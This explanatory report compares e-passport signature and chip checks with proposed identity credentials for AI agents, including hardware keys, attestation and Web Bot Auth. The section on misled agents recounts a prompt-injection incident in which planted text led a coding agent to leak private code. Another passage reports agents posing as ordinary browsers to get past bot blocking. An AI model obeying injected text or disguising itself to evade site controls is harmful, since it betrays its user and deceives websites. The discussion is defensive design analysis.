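The State Department could at least check an application against a source other than the applicant. In one of the two refused cases, an examiner compared the application with a state registry's birth records. State registries record births long before people apply for passports, and they have no stake in the applications.

A passport's signature can be no more reliable than the civil records behind it and the examiner's use of them, and those records are uneven. Government Executive reported that more than 6,000 US jurisdictions issue birth certificates and that more than 14,000 versions were in circulation. The department told GAO that it could not check birth certificates in real time. Fraud with Puerto Rican certificates was so widespread that in December 2009 the island's government passed a law invalidating every one issued before 1 July 2010.

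There is no equivalent record of an agent's beginning. Deployers come closest to providing one, because they can log each instance when a user starts it and they know which model is running. But they are vouching for their own products and customers, and some people run agents on their own machines without a deployer. In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested an automated service for those people, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. It could confirm that someone controls a key or a domain, but would have no independent information about the agent.

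Registration without any check can be worse than useless. South describes an option in MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, that lets any software register with a server and receive credentials. If registration is open to the public, the server fills up with clients that have identifiers but no link to a real developer or company, so the server has no way to determine who they are.

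An agent credential could build on existing registers of people and companies. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe identity binding, in which someone authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to number plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity from the public and disclose it when the law requires, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

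Operators would then have to keep their own lists of agents. In October 2025, Singapore's cybersecurity agency called for a register of trusted agents within each organisation, according to Otsuka and colleagues. China's filing system goes further in that it creates a state register, but it lists generative AI services open to the public, not the individual agents running on them.

This arrangement gives a shop a company to contact and relies on the company to identify its own agents. Chan and colleagues note, however, that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Otsuka and colleagues expect strict requirements to exclude honest hobbyists and small organisations that cannot afford the paperwork, some of whom would carry on through unofficial channels. These objections are stronger when a registered identity is required for reading a web page than when it is required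 for moving large sums of money.

### Certifying what an agent can do

Several of the agent schemes aim to certify something like good character, which passports do not. The case for them starts with situations where knowing the operator is not enough. Suppose Anna's agent must send her medical details to a clinic's agent. She would like to know whether the clinic's agent deletes sensitive information after use, which tools it can access, and whether a human reviews what it does. Chan and colleagues list all of these as claims a certificate might contain. If people preferred agents with good certificates, developers would also have a reason to build safer agents. A certificate could also help with redress, for example if an auditor confirmed that hostile instructions had misled an agent before it acted.

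Without certificates, Anna would have to trust the clinic's description or test the agent herself. Sometimes she can avoid both by checking the result. A customer who orders software from an agent can run the code to see whether it works, even if the agent is generally unreliable. But Anna can't run a similar test to find out whether an agent has secretly kept a copy of her records, so a certificate would be more useful in that case.

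The main objection is that an agent may change after someone has certified it, and its test results can go out of date overnight. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of that April, had not updated the system card since the first release. The system card describes the model's tests and risks, so anyone who followed a link to it from an ID would have read about an older version. Passports have less of this problem because a person's date of birth never changes and border officers can cope with a ten-year-old photograph.

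Otsuka and colleagues describe one remedy, a proposal to include a hash of the model's parameters and the software version in the agent's identity record, so that any modification invalidates the record. This would detect the overnight replacement of ShopHelper's model, but not a change in behaviour caused by something the agent reads, such as instructions hidden in a web page, because the model and its hash stay the same. The same model can also give different answers to the same input.

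Another approach is to let trust expire quickly. In APKI, an agent's trust score falls over time unless the services it deals with report good behaviour. At a typical rate of two points an hour, a score of 80 drops to 60 after ten hours. But the score falls for lack of good reports, whether or not the agent has changed. An idle agent loses points even if it is unchanged. If an operator replaces the model behind a busy agent, the agent can keep its high score until something goes wrong and a service reports it. Hourly renewal has a similar weakness unless the authority demands fresh evidence each time. APKI does require such evidence, but repeating a serious safety evaluation every half hour would be impractical.

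An auditor could instead examine the agent's history while the agent is working and certify that it has found no hostile instructions. This check happens at the right time, but it lets the auditor see everything in the history, including Anna's medical details. Chan and colleagues consider how to do this privately an open problem.

Certifiers can also fail to do their job. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies, often without any check. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, since untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate. They suggest that certifiers be open about their methods and subject to oversight, which would require another body to oversee them.

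The objection is weaker for claims about an agent's tools, spending limit or model. The operator knows when it changes these and can withdraw or reissue the certificate at the same time, so certificates suit such claims. A claim that an agent will not disclose private information depends on everything the agent later reads and does, and can become false without the operator changing anything or noticing. A certificate for that kind of claim is better read as a dated test report that gives the version tested and the test conditions.

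## Tying a credential to its holder

An exact copy of a passport's data passes passive authentication, and an AI agent can likewise present a copy of another agent's certificate. The verifier therefore needs further evidence that whoever presents a credential is its proper holder. Passports use two kinds of evidence, a secret key inside the chip and the holder's face.

### The key inside the chip

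Active authentication is the older way to test for the key. As Hoepman and colleagues describe it, the chip holds a private key that it can use but never reveals. The matching public key is in one of the data groups, so the state's signed list of hashes covers it.

1. The reader sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The reader checks this signature with the public key from the data group.

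A copy of the chip has the public key but not the private key, so it cannot sign the number the reader sends. Replaying an earlier answer doesn't work, because the number is different each time. A forger could put a new key pair on the copy, but the new public key would not match the signed list of hashes.

Hoepman and colleagues point out a drawback. The reader chooses the number, so the border authority could encode the place and time of the crossing in it. Anyone could then check the chip's signature as evidence that the passport had been there.

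Chip authentication avoids this. The chip and the reader each combine their own private number with the other's public value to get the same secret. Suppose they use powers of 5 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The chip's permanent private number is 3, and 5³ = 125 leaves a remainder of 10, so its public value is 10. The reader picks 4 as its private number for this session, and 5⁴ = 625 leaves a remainder of 4, so it sends 4 as its public value.

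- The chip computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18.
- The reader computes 10⁴ = 10,000, which also leaves 18.

The chip and the reader encrypt the rest of their conversation with a key derived from their shared secret, which is 18 in this example. A copied chip has the public value, 10, but not the private value, 3, so it cannot compute the shared secret and the reader cannot decrypt its replies. Real values are so large that nobody can feasibly work out the private value from the public one. A recording of the conversation proves nothing to anyone else, because the reader also has the shared secret and its operator could have invented both sides.

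Both methods depend on nobody being able to extract the private key. According to GAO, US passport chips have defences against people who open them up, including light and temperature sensors and encrypted memory. GAO accepts that complete protection is impossible and says the aim is to make such an attack prohibitively expensive.

### Who uses the test

ICAO leaves both methods optional for the state that issues the passport and for the border authority that reads it. ICAO's 2021 edition keeps this rule for ordinary e-passports and requires chip authentication only for chips with certain extra functions, such as storing electronic visas.

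Most countries' passports supported one of the two clone detection methods, according to Signicat's *Cloning Detection in Different Countries*, which draws on the digital identity company's own scanning data up to May 2025. US passports appeared to support neither. Only 76% of British passports supported one, because the UK did not begin using clone detection until 2016. These figures cover only the documents in Signicat's logs, and the company does not guarantee that they are correct. Support for a method can also fail in practice. ICAO's *TAG/TRIP/5 Report* (2025), the record of an expert meeting, notes that some states implement chip authentication but leave out data that passport readers need for it.

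A security check protects a passport only if the reader performs it, as the Dutch researcher Jeroen van Beek demonstrated in 2008. EDRi's *Cloning e-passports* (2008) reported that standard reader software accepted chips on which he had replaced the photographs. The Register's *Researcher gives Elvis and bin Laden fake e-passports* (2008) explained that the result at a real border would depend on the reader. Some early readers might not check the signature at all, and others lacked the issuing state's certificate. A complete signature check would have detected these altered chips, but detecting an exact copy requires a test of the chip's key.

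### The holder's face

A borrowed passport passes the key test because its chip is the original. Hoepman and colleagues reported that people sometimes borrowed passports to cross borders illegally and then returned them. Comparing faces is meant to stop this. The officer or machine only has to decide whether the traveller matches the photograph in the passport, which is easier than finding one person among millions.

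The chip helps here too, since a borrower cannot replace the signed photograph without invalidating the signature. But the officer has to see the photograph stored on the chip. In 2010, most inspection lanes had no chip reader, even at the 33 US airports that had some, and GAO pointed out that the photographs on the chips would have helped officers detect impostors.

A face identifies a holder less reliably than a key does, because resemblance is a matter of degree. A look-alike with a borrowed passport can pass every test described so far. Hoepman and colleagues thought politicians greatly overrated biometrics. They cited a Dutch trial with almost 15,000 participants in which failure to capture usable biometrics was a significant problem, especially among young and elderly people.

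States are working on passports that travellers can carry on a phone. In the first version that ICAO describes, the traveller copies the signed data from the booklet to a phone and sends them to the border authority before the journey. On arrival, the authority compares faces and the traveller taps the booklet on a reader, which tests the chip's key. A later version could do without the booklet and keep the key in the phone. Experts at ICAO's 2025 meeting listed several problems with this, including how to store the key securely, who would certify the phones and how to stop someone from secretly relaying messages between a phone and a reader.

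An agent's credential has the same problems, since it too depends on a general-purpose device. It also lacks the face.

### What agents can use instead

Many agents have credentials that are easier to copy than a passport chip. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests, much like a password. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) calls such credentials bearer secrets because whoever holds one can use it from any machine. The paper describes a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.

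An AI agent is no harder to copy than its credential, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can keep an instance unique without tying it to hardware. Researchers have proposed four substitutes for a passport's chip and its holder's face, often in combination.

The closest equivalent to a passport chip is a private key stored in secure hardware, such as a laptop's security chip. The hardware signs on request but does not release the key, so a thief who copies the whole disk still can't sign with the key on another machine.

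Attestation provides evidence about the software around the key. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where code runs in isolation from the rest of the machine. The hardware can produce signed evidence of which program is running there, typically a hash, and a shop compares this with the version it expects. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that without such a check, an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine. The shop still has to learn from someone which versions to trust.

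A service can also bind a credential to one session by issuing a temporary access token that works only with a particular private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) adopts a stricter method from an earlier system, SAGA, which combines one-time keys with limits on how much an agent may do.

Finally, a person can approve individual actions, usually on their own phone. People commonly unlock their phones with a face or fingerprint, so this reintroduces a biometric check, although it checks the person approving the action rather than the agent.

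### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's paper, from November 2026, combines all four. It starts from passkeys, the key pairs that many people now use in place of passwords. A phone or laptop keeps a separate private key for each website, and the browser determines which site each key may be used for, so a fake site can't obtain a login for the real one. Agents can't use passkeys directly because each use requires a human gesture. Ganesan therefore places a separate program, the authenticator, between the agent and the services it calls, so that the agent can request a signature but never holds a key.

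Suppose a developer, Ben, wants a coding agent to work on one project until Friday.

1. The authenticator creates a key pair in secure hardware, for use only with the service that hosts Ben's code.
2. Ben reads a plain-language summary of what the agent may do and signs this mandate with his own passkey. It covers the permitted services and actions, the expiry date, and the actions that need fresh approval, such as publishing a software package.
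3. The agent asks to upload some code. The authenticator checks the mandate, then signs a record of the action together with the service's address, a random challenge from the service and a counter that goes up each time.
4. When the agent asks to publish a package, the authenticator sends a summary to Ben's phone. His approval covers that one action and nobody can reuse it.
5. The service checks the signature, challenge, counter, mandate and any approval. If all are in order, it issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

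The random challenge does the same job as the reader's number in active authentication. The address in step 3 comes from the software that manages the agent's network connection, not from the model. If a web page tricks the agent into contacting a false site, that site cannot obtain a signature that works at the real one.

The service also learns how well the agent's key is protected.

| Level | Where the key is | What the service learns about the agent's software |
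|---|---|---|
| 3 | In a trusted execution environment | The hardware isolates the agent's code, and signed measurements cover the software that runs it |
| 2 | In dedicated secure hardware | Nothing that the hardware guarantees |
| 1 | In the operating system's key store, or with a cloud identity only | Nothing that the hardware guarantees |
| 0 | In ordinary software | Nothing that the hardware guarantees |

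A laptop would typically reach level 2, so a service dealing with Ben's laptop would know that the key was in secure hardware but not whether someone had modified the agent.

Ganesan has not built a full version of the authenticator and reports no measurements of its speed, ease of use or security. Ganesan argues informally that the design meets its goals and leaves formal proofs for later. Based on reports of five real incidents, Ganesan also judges that the design would have blocked three and contained two. The chosen incidents involved coding agents or developers' credentials, the kind the design is meant to prevent.

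One of the three "blocked" cases is a worm that stole publishing tokens and inserted itself into its victims' packages. Under the design, stolen credentials would not work on another machine, and each publication would need a person's approval. The approval step depends on how carefully people review the requests. Ganesan acknowledges that frequent prompts can cause approval fatigue and calls for user studies.

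Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator relies on an ordinary software check to confirm that it launched the program itself. An intruder with administrator rights can defeat that check. Services must also trust the hardware and cloud companies whose keys back the attestation. Hardware evidence can let different services recognise the same device, which adds to the tracking problem that Flanagan described. Sending only the protection level reduces this problem but does not remove it.

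### A credential lent to another agent

Suppose Anna's shopping agent has permission to request a refund from a shop and passes the job to another company's agent. If the credential is an API key, the second agent now has a complete copy of it, and the shop cannot tell the two agents apart.

A hardware key prevents copying but not all lending. The second agent can send its requests to the first, which has them signed on Anna's machine and passes them on, so the shop receives a valid signature from the right key. This is like using a borrowed passport, except that the shop has no face to check against a photo. Anna's mandate still limits the damage, because the borrower can get signatures only for actions the mandate permits.

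In Ganesan's design, an agent can openly share its work with a second agent if Anna's mandate allows it. The second agent receives its own key and a narrower mandate. If Anna's mandate covers refunds and order histories at two shops until Friday, the second agent's might cover order histories at one shop until Wednesday. It could not cover purchases, a third shop or Saturday. The second agent's key would also need at least the minimum protection that Anna's mandate requires. If agents follow the rules, the shop can then see which one is acting, but an agent could still relay requests without saying so.

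The counter helps if someone copies a key. Suppose the shop has seen signature number 57 from Anna's agent, and a copy of the key then produces another number 57. A number that fails to rise suggests that two copies are in use, so the shop revokes the credential. But if the thief used the copy while Anna's agent was idle, the shop would notice nothing until her agent next made a request.

### An agent misled by what it reads

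In the first of Ganesan's five incidents, from 2025, someone posted a malicious message in a public software project. A developer's agent read it, followed its instructions, and copied material from the developer's private projects into a public one. The attacker stole no credential. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the text it is working on in the same form, as words.

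With every protection described above, this agent would have correctly passed every check. Its key would have been in secure hardware, its session would have been fresh, and its credential would have named the right developer. Attestation would have shown unmodified software, since the message changed none of the agent's program files. The agent's mistake was treating a stranger's text as an order, which none of these checks tests for.

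A traveller tricked into carrying a parcel of drugs would also pass every passport check. Finding the parcel is the job of customs officers, who search the luggage, so the passport is not at fault.

Checking each action an agent takes is the closest equivalent to searching a traveller's luggage. Ganesan judges that a mandate naming particular projects would have contained the 2025 incident, because the authenticator would not have published anything outside those projects. But some jobs require an agent both to read private files and to post in public, so their mandates must allow both. Ganesan concedes that an attacker can still misuse any service the mandate permits. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* similarly calls hardware confinement "necessary but not sufficient", because a misled agent can still use its legitimate access to signing. Human approval can catch the misuse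 if the harmful action requires approval and the person reviewing it notices something odd.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that attests the behaviour of agents on high-performance computing clusters. It derives limits from the job an agent is permitted to do and attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within them. It also looks for patterns across several agents on the same cluster. This addresses the problem more directly than checking keys or software, but someone has to define the job precisely enough. If an agent is permitted to issue refunds, a refund to the wrong account stays within the limits unless they specify the account. Such limits would be hard to write for a consumer's agent that has to infer its task from a forwarded email.

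### How far the comparison with the chip holds

Hardware binding protects an agent's credential against copying, as the chip does for a passport. In four of Ganesan's five incidents, attackers obtained tokens or other secrets, which would have been much harder to steal if they had never left the hardware. But the five incidents were hand-picked, so they do not show how common such theft is.

The protection is weaker for agents than for passports in one respect, even against borrowing. A passport chip has to be within about ten centimetres of the reader, but an agent's key may be on any machine with an internet connection, so a valid answer is weak evidence of who sent the original request.

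The larger difference is that a shop has nobody to look at after it checks an agent's key. At a border, the chip's key shows that the original chip is on the reader, and the officer then looks at the person who handed over the booklet. A shop that checks an agent's hardware key learns where the key is, but not whether the agent is acting on Anna's request or on a sentence in a web page. Through attestation, the shop can also learn which software is using the key, but not what that software has read.

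A shop should therefore choose its safeguards according to the loss it fears. A hardware key is a strong defence against stolen logins. If the worry is a misled agent, it is better to limit the action itself, for instance by issuing refunds only to the card used for the purchase.

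## Issuing credentials without checking them

A state can put signed chips in all its passports and still be unable to check the chips in other states' passports. Adoption figures for e-passports tend not to distinguish between five separate steps.

1. The state issues passports with signed chips.
2. It joins the Public Key Directory (PKD), ICAO's central service for sharing the certificates and revocation lists that passport readers need.
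3. It uploads its own certificates, so that other states can check its passports.
4. It downloads other states' certificates and delivers them to the computers at its borders.
5. Its officers or machines check the signature when a traveller arrives.

A state that only uploads its certificates to the directory lets others check its passports but gains no protection at its own border. States can also exchange certificates directly, so directory membership is neither necessary nor sufficient for checking passports.

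### What the membership figures count

The usual figure for e-passport issuers, more than 140 states and other bodies, comes from ICAO's *ePassport Basics* and is getting old, since ICAO (2019) was already using it. In July 2025, ICAO (2025) told its assembly that 160 member states reported issuing e-passports, but that some of these passports did not fully meet the standard and might create a false sense of security.

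The directory opened in March 2007 with six participants. ICAO publishes the date each participant joined, and ICAO (2026) gives the latest total.

| Date | Participants in the directory |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 8 |
| End of 2014 | 45 |
| End of 2019 | 71 |
| End of 2025 | 107 |
| June 2026 | 110 |

These counts include participants that are not states, such as the United Nations, the European Union, the Southern African Development Community, Hong Kong, Macao and Bermuda. In July 2025, 160 states reported issuing e-passports, while the directory had 104 participants, 98 of them states. At least 62 states were therefore issuing e-passports without participating in the directory. States can also join long after they start issuing. Belgium, the first issuer, joined in October 2013, nine years after it started.

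Slightly fewer participants have uploaded country certificates than have joined the directory. ICAO compiles a master list, a signed collection of many states' country certificates. According to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026), the list held 536 certificates from 95 issuers at the end of 2025, covering both old and current country keys. The directory had 107 participants, so at least 12 were missing from the list. Nine of the participants had joined within the previous 15 months, which is how long ICAO gives new participants to supply a country certificate.

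There appears to be no public figure for the last two steps, because ICAO does not publish how many states download certificates regularly or how many border posts check signatures. The directory system it launched in March 2026 helps participants monitor their own uploads and downloads. The number of states that download regularly is probably well below the membership, because in September 2026 ICAO was still urging existing participants to make full use of the directory.

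### The United States, 2006 to 2022

The United States joined the directory in November 2007, less than two years after it issued its first e-passports. But in January 2010, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could not fully verify the signature on any country's passports, including U.S. passports.

Part of the problem was that too few chip readers had been installed. DHS had bought 500 and in 2006 installed 237 of them at 33 airports, 212 in inspection lanes and 25 in training areas. These airports handled about 97% of travellers from visa-waiver countries, but most of their inspection lanes had no reader, and neither did their secondary inspection areas. US citizens mostly went through lanes without readers. DHS had installed no more since 2006, and many of the remaining readers were in storage.

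The lanes that did have readers could not complete the check either. When an officer put a passport on the reader, the workstation

1. compared the text on the chip with the printed page,
2. hashed the data on the chip and compared the results with the signed list of hashes,
3. tested the signature, if it could, with the certificate stored on the chip, and checked the expiry dates, and
4. compared the hash of the photograph with the one it had stored if the passport had been through before.

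The system did not check that the certificate came from the issuing state. The tests it did run would catch the simpler forgeries of Anna Berg's passport, but would miss one with a false certificate for the forger's own key, which takes little extra effort to add. The stored hash would reveal a new photograph in a passport the system had already recorded, but a completely false passport would have no hash from an earlier visit to compare against.

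DHS had tested the missing step but never put it into operation. Officials told GAO that nobody had decided which part of the department would run the database of certificates. Responsibility for the readers had passed to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that inspects travellers, and CBP had set aside no money to install them. Chips also took longer to read than expected, which made officials less keen on the readers and the database. In 2008 DHS gave CBP $11.4 million for readers in every lane, and at the time of the audit CBP planned to finish installing them in fiscal year 2011.

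DHS found a partial substitute that worked for US passports. From October 2008, officers at suitably equipped workstations could call up the photograph held by the State Department and compare it with the traveller. This was possible because DHS could get records from another part of the government. It didn't help with foreign passports, the ones Congress had required to carry chips.

DHS agreed with GAO's recommendations, but eight years later CBP still lacked the software. *Wyden, McCaskill Urge Customs and Border Protection to Turn On Anti-Forgery Features* (2018), a press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, describes a letter that he and Senator Claire McCaskill sent CBP that February. They asked the agency to work out the true cost of checking signatures and to put a plan into effect by 1 January 2019.

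CBP deployed the system in June 2022, more than 15 years after the October 2006 deadline for other countries' chips and 12 years after the audit. According to *Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security*, a later release from the same office, the agency had by then validated more than 3 million passports from visa-waiver countries, and the system had contributed to 12 arrests. The system raised an alert, and officers in secondary inspection then found that the documents were fraudulent.

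That is about one arrest for every 250,000 passports, but the figure is hard to interpret. Officers might have caught some of the 12 without the alert. Forgers who know about the check may also stay away or switch to borrowed genuine passports. Nobody can work out from these arrests how many forged chips got through before 2022.

CBP said it could now check passports from every visa-waiver country except Andorra. That includes Denmark and Portugal, which were not on ICAO's list of directory participants at the end of 2025, so CBP must have obtained their certificates some other way. The United States had been in the directory for 14 years before it began checking signatures at its borders.

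### Who pays and who benefits

A state that issues e-passports pays for the chips and the signing system, but the signature is useful mainly at other states' borders. ICAO told its assembly in 2019 that an e-passport provides "no added security" if border control cannot validate it. That is slightly overstated, since the photograph on the chip can still help an officer catch an impostor.

The border authority pays for the readers, the certificate database and the staff, but it shares the benefit with other states, because a person stopped at one border cannot travel on to the next. ICAO calls the benefits of validation "collective, cumulative and universal". Benefits shared this way give each state a reason to leave the checking to others. An authority that doesn't check also has no record of the forgeries it misses, so it is under little pressure to start.

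Directory fees are too small to explain much of this. Participants pay US$18,421.85 for 2026, down from US$20,795 in 2025. Under the new contract, the operator's share of the fee falls by about $300 for every five participants that join. The 2026 fee comes to less than one cent per passport for a state that issues two million a year and $1.84 for a state that issues 10,000, which is still small compared with the cost of making a passport.

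In July 2024, ICAO wrote to states that issued e-passports but had not joined, asking them to join or explain why not. Only seven gave reasons, which included cost, lack of knowledge and unfinished discussions about which authority was responsible. Seven replies are weak evidence about the other states, but responsibility was also a problem in Washington, where the State Department issued passports and DHS inspected them.

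Reading chips also lengthens queues, which everyone in the hall notices, unlike a forged passport that gets through. GAO gave no reading times, so this example assumes an extra five seconds per chip. If 300 passengers from one flight go through six lanes, each lane handles 50 of them, and the last person waits just over four minutes longer. The delay grows when several flights land together.

ICAO's rules do little to change these incentives. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 28 to Annex 9* (2020) only recommends that states issuing e-passports join the directory. States that join must upload the data needed to check their passports, although supplying the country certificate is enough to comply. A state can also depart from this requirement by notifying ICAO that its practice differs from the standard. ICAO admits that states do not always keep these notifications up to date.

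Neither rule requires a border authority to download a certificate or check a signature. ICAO describes authentication as mandatory under Document 9303 but relies on persuasion to get states to do it. In 2025 its assembly passed a resolution calling on states to join the directory, upload their data and use the directory at their borders.

Automated gates give border authorities their own reason to check signatures. Reading the chip slowed travellers down at staffed desks, but a gate has no officer to feel the paper or question the traveller. It has to compare the traveller's face with the photograph on the chip, and it relies on the signature to show that the photograph is genuine. ICAO wrote in a piece for the Biometrics Institute's anniversary report that most gates read and authenticate the chip, so an authority that buys gates to shorten queues usually gets signature checks as well.

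### Who signs and who checks on the web

With AI agents, the companies that check signatures have in some ways moved faster than those that issue them. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) traces the scheme, which signs agents' web requests, to a May 2025 proposal by Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for websites. Cloudflare was using the signatures to verify bots by that July, more than a year before the IETF's working group adopted a draft of the protocol.

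One such company can make the check available to a large part of the web. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare put the company's share at more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most visited sites in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, describes its own similar service in *The new reality of automated traffic*. Vercel, which hosts websites, and Shopify, which runs online shops, have also added support. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, Amazon added the check to its web firewall in November 2025, six months after Cloudflare's proposal, and lets verified agents through by default at no extra cost.

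In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build payment schemes that use the same kind of signature. One of these schemes has since carried the Netherlands' first card payment started by an AI agent.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. For 21 agents, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections, and one product advertised that it could get past bot-blocking systems.

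Other companies have since started signing their agents' requests. Amazon's agent service signs its browser traffic. In May 2026, Google published instructions for checking its agent's signatures, but it calls the feature experimental, signs only some requests and advises sites to keep relying on network addresses. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October. Muse had not identified itself to websites before then. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot-detection company, noticed the change in his firm's traffic and wrote that it still saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta.

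Nobody appears to have published the share of all agent traffic that carries a signature. Weiss and colleagues report that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but that count includes search engines and crawlers that collect training data. Any such figure would also soon be out of date. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate by the security firm HUMAN that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year.

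The difference in pace makes sense given who bears the burden. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's argument that agents mostly burden the sites they visit. Cloudflare sells protection to websites, so it has an interest in saying this, but a site with that burden does have a reason to check signatures. An operator has less reason to sign, because a signature makes its agent easier to block. Operators that don't sign face no equivalent of the American visa threat unless websites penalize them.

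### What happens to an agent that cannot prove its name

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) tested 10,000 of the most popular websites and found that some do turn AI agents away. Their software requested the same pages, identifying itself sometimes as the Chrome browser and sometimes as an AI agent. Everything else about the requests stayed the same, including the network connection. They also fetched each page three times as Chrome to see how much it changed on its own between visits.

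| Name given in the request | Share of sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's agent | 21% |
| The AI agents and crawlers tested | 18–28%, depending on the name |
| An unknown bot | 5.7% |
| The Firefox browser | 0.5% |

Another 5% of sites sent the supposed ChatGPT agent a different page from the one they sent Chrome. Only the name had changed, so it must have caused the refusals.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether proving the agent's identity would help. They had a genuine Claude agent fetch 326 of the pages from a network address that its developer, Anthropic, publishes as its own. It received 77% of the pages that their imitation had been denied. The proof was the address and not a signature, so the test is evidence for verified identity in general rather than for signatures in particular. It also covered only reading public pages, not logging in or using shopping carts, where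 a site may be stricter.

An operator's agent can thus prove who it is, give its name without proof, or pass as an ordinary browser. Giving an honest name without proof gets the least access. Adding proof recovers most of the lost pages, but an agent that passes as Chrome never loses them. Until sites can recognise such agents by other means, an operator that cares only about access has little reason to sign.

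An operator also can't easily find out in advance where it will need proof, whereas a traveller can look up whether a country requires a chip. Websites can publish rules for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, but 88% of the refusals that Chen and colleagues measured for agents fetching pages on a user's behalf did not appear there. A few intermediaries were responsible for most refusals.

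Sites vary in how they treat signed and unsigned agents. Akamai lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block an agent, even one with a valid signature. The guide at specification.website advises sites to keep treating unsigned traffic as they did before and not penalize it. This protects ordinary visitors, whose browsers don't sign anything, and small operators that have not set up keys.

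### Would a mandate repeat the American gap?

Suppose a law required every agent to carry a signed credential but did not require websites to check it. One objection is that this would repeat what the United States did with passports. Congress required other countries to put chips in their passports, but the US border agency took more than 15 years to check them properly. Under the agent law, operators would pay for keys and certificates and regulators would count the credentials, but a shop that ignored them would be no safer than before.

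The usual reply is that online checks are much cheaper to deploy. A border authority needs a reader in every lane and staff who know what to do with the result. A website can often turn on checks through the company that already relays its traffic, and software fetches the keys. *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026) reports DataDome's claim that it can assess an agent's session in under two milliseconds without the shop rebuilding its checkout. This is a vendor's figure for checking behaviour rather than signatures, but checking a signature does not need a passport reader or a longer queue either.

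The reply is right about the equipment, and how quickly Cloudflare and Amazon added the check supports it. But even the 212 American lanes that had readers could not complete the check, because no office maintained the certificates. On the web, someone similarly has to decide which operators' keys to accept. Cloudflare does this for its customers by making operators register their keys first. The check is easy for a small shop largely because Cloudflare makes that decision for it.

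A check that takes little effort may also cover little. Under Web Bot Auth, a signature must cover the website's domain but need not cover the page requested or the content of an order. Cloudflare doesn't test whether someone has sent the same signed request before, but advises operators to let signatures expire after about a minute. This may be enough for deciding who can read a page. A shop about to pay a refund would want the signature to cover the details of the refund, and it can't tell from a simple "verified" label whether the signature does.

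The shop also has to act on the result. The relaying company can pass it along with the request, but the check has no effect if the shop treats verified and unverified agents alike. There are no public figures on how many sites treat them differently, just as there are none on how many borders check passports.

A duty to check would be harder to write for websites than for borders. An officer can usually tell from the cover whether a passport should have a chip. A website that receives an unsigned request often can't tell whether it came from a person or from an agent that should have signed. If the law required sites to refuse all unsigned requests, they would have to turn away nearly every human visitor. If it required them to check only the signatures they receive, a dishonest operator could avoid the check by leaving the signature out.

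A duty to check is therefore more workable for actions where a site can demand evidence from everyone, human or not. Payment is the clearest case, since every customer must already show authority to use a card. Card networks set conditions for both the banks that issue cards and the shops that accept them, so they could require signing and checking together, which ICAO has never been able to do with states. Visa and Mastercard already have technical schemes, but there is no public count of the shops that check agents' signatures before taking a payment.

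## When a check fails on a genuine credential

Where a border authority acts on signature checks, its officers have to decide what to do with people whose genuine passports fail. A shop that turns away AI agents whose signatures fail will face the same decision about genuine agents.

### Three outcomes

A signature check can end in one of three ways.

- The passport is *valid* if the reader completed every step and everything matched.
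- It is *invalid* if the reader had all it needed and something did not match, such as a hash that differs from the one on the signed list.
- The result is *undetermined* if the reader could not finish the check.

An undetermined result is much weaker evidence of forgery than an invalid one because many innocent faults can cause it, although a forger may also want the check to stop halfway. Rajeshkumar, who edited the part of Document 9303 on certificates, writes in *e-Passport Validation and Fraud Detection* (2022) that the outcome is "seldom a binary result" and describes screens that reduce it to a traffic light. The same red or amber light can mean an unreadable chip, a poor face match, a failed signature or a name on a watchlist, so the officer learns little about what to do next.

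Sometimes the reader lacks the issuing state's certificate. By Rajeshkumar's count, more than 150 countries were issuing e-passports in 2022, but all the master lists together covered only 107 issuers. Border authorities had to get the other certificates directly from the issuing states. A reader with an expired revocation list can't check whether the state has since withdrawn the document signer's certificate. According to ICAO, in May 2025 the operator of the Public Key Directory began warning participants before their lists and certificates expired.

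A chip may also fail to respond. ICAO's *Guidance to Border Control Authorities on Handling ePassports that Fail to Read* (2008) lists causes including damaged antennas, faulty readers and officers who don't give the chip enough time. A passport that has been through a washing machine can fail even if its chip still works, because the reader unlocks the chip with text printed inside the booklet, which washing can damage. If the reader can't read that text, the officer can type it in.

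A badly encoded field causes more trouble, because it can make a reader report a genuine passport as invalid.

### Passports with faulty data

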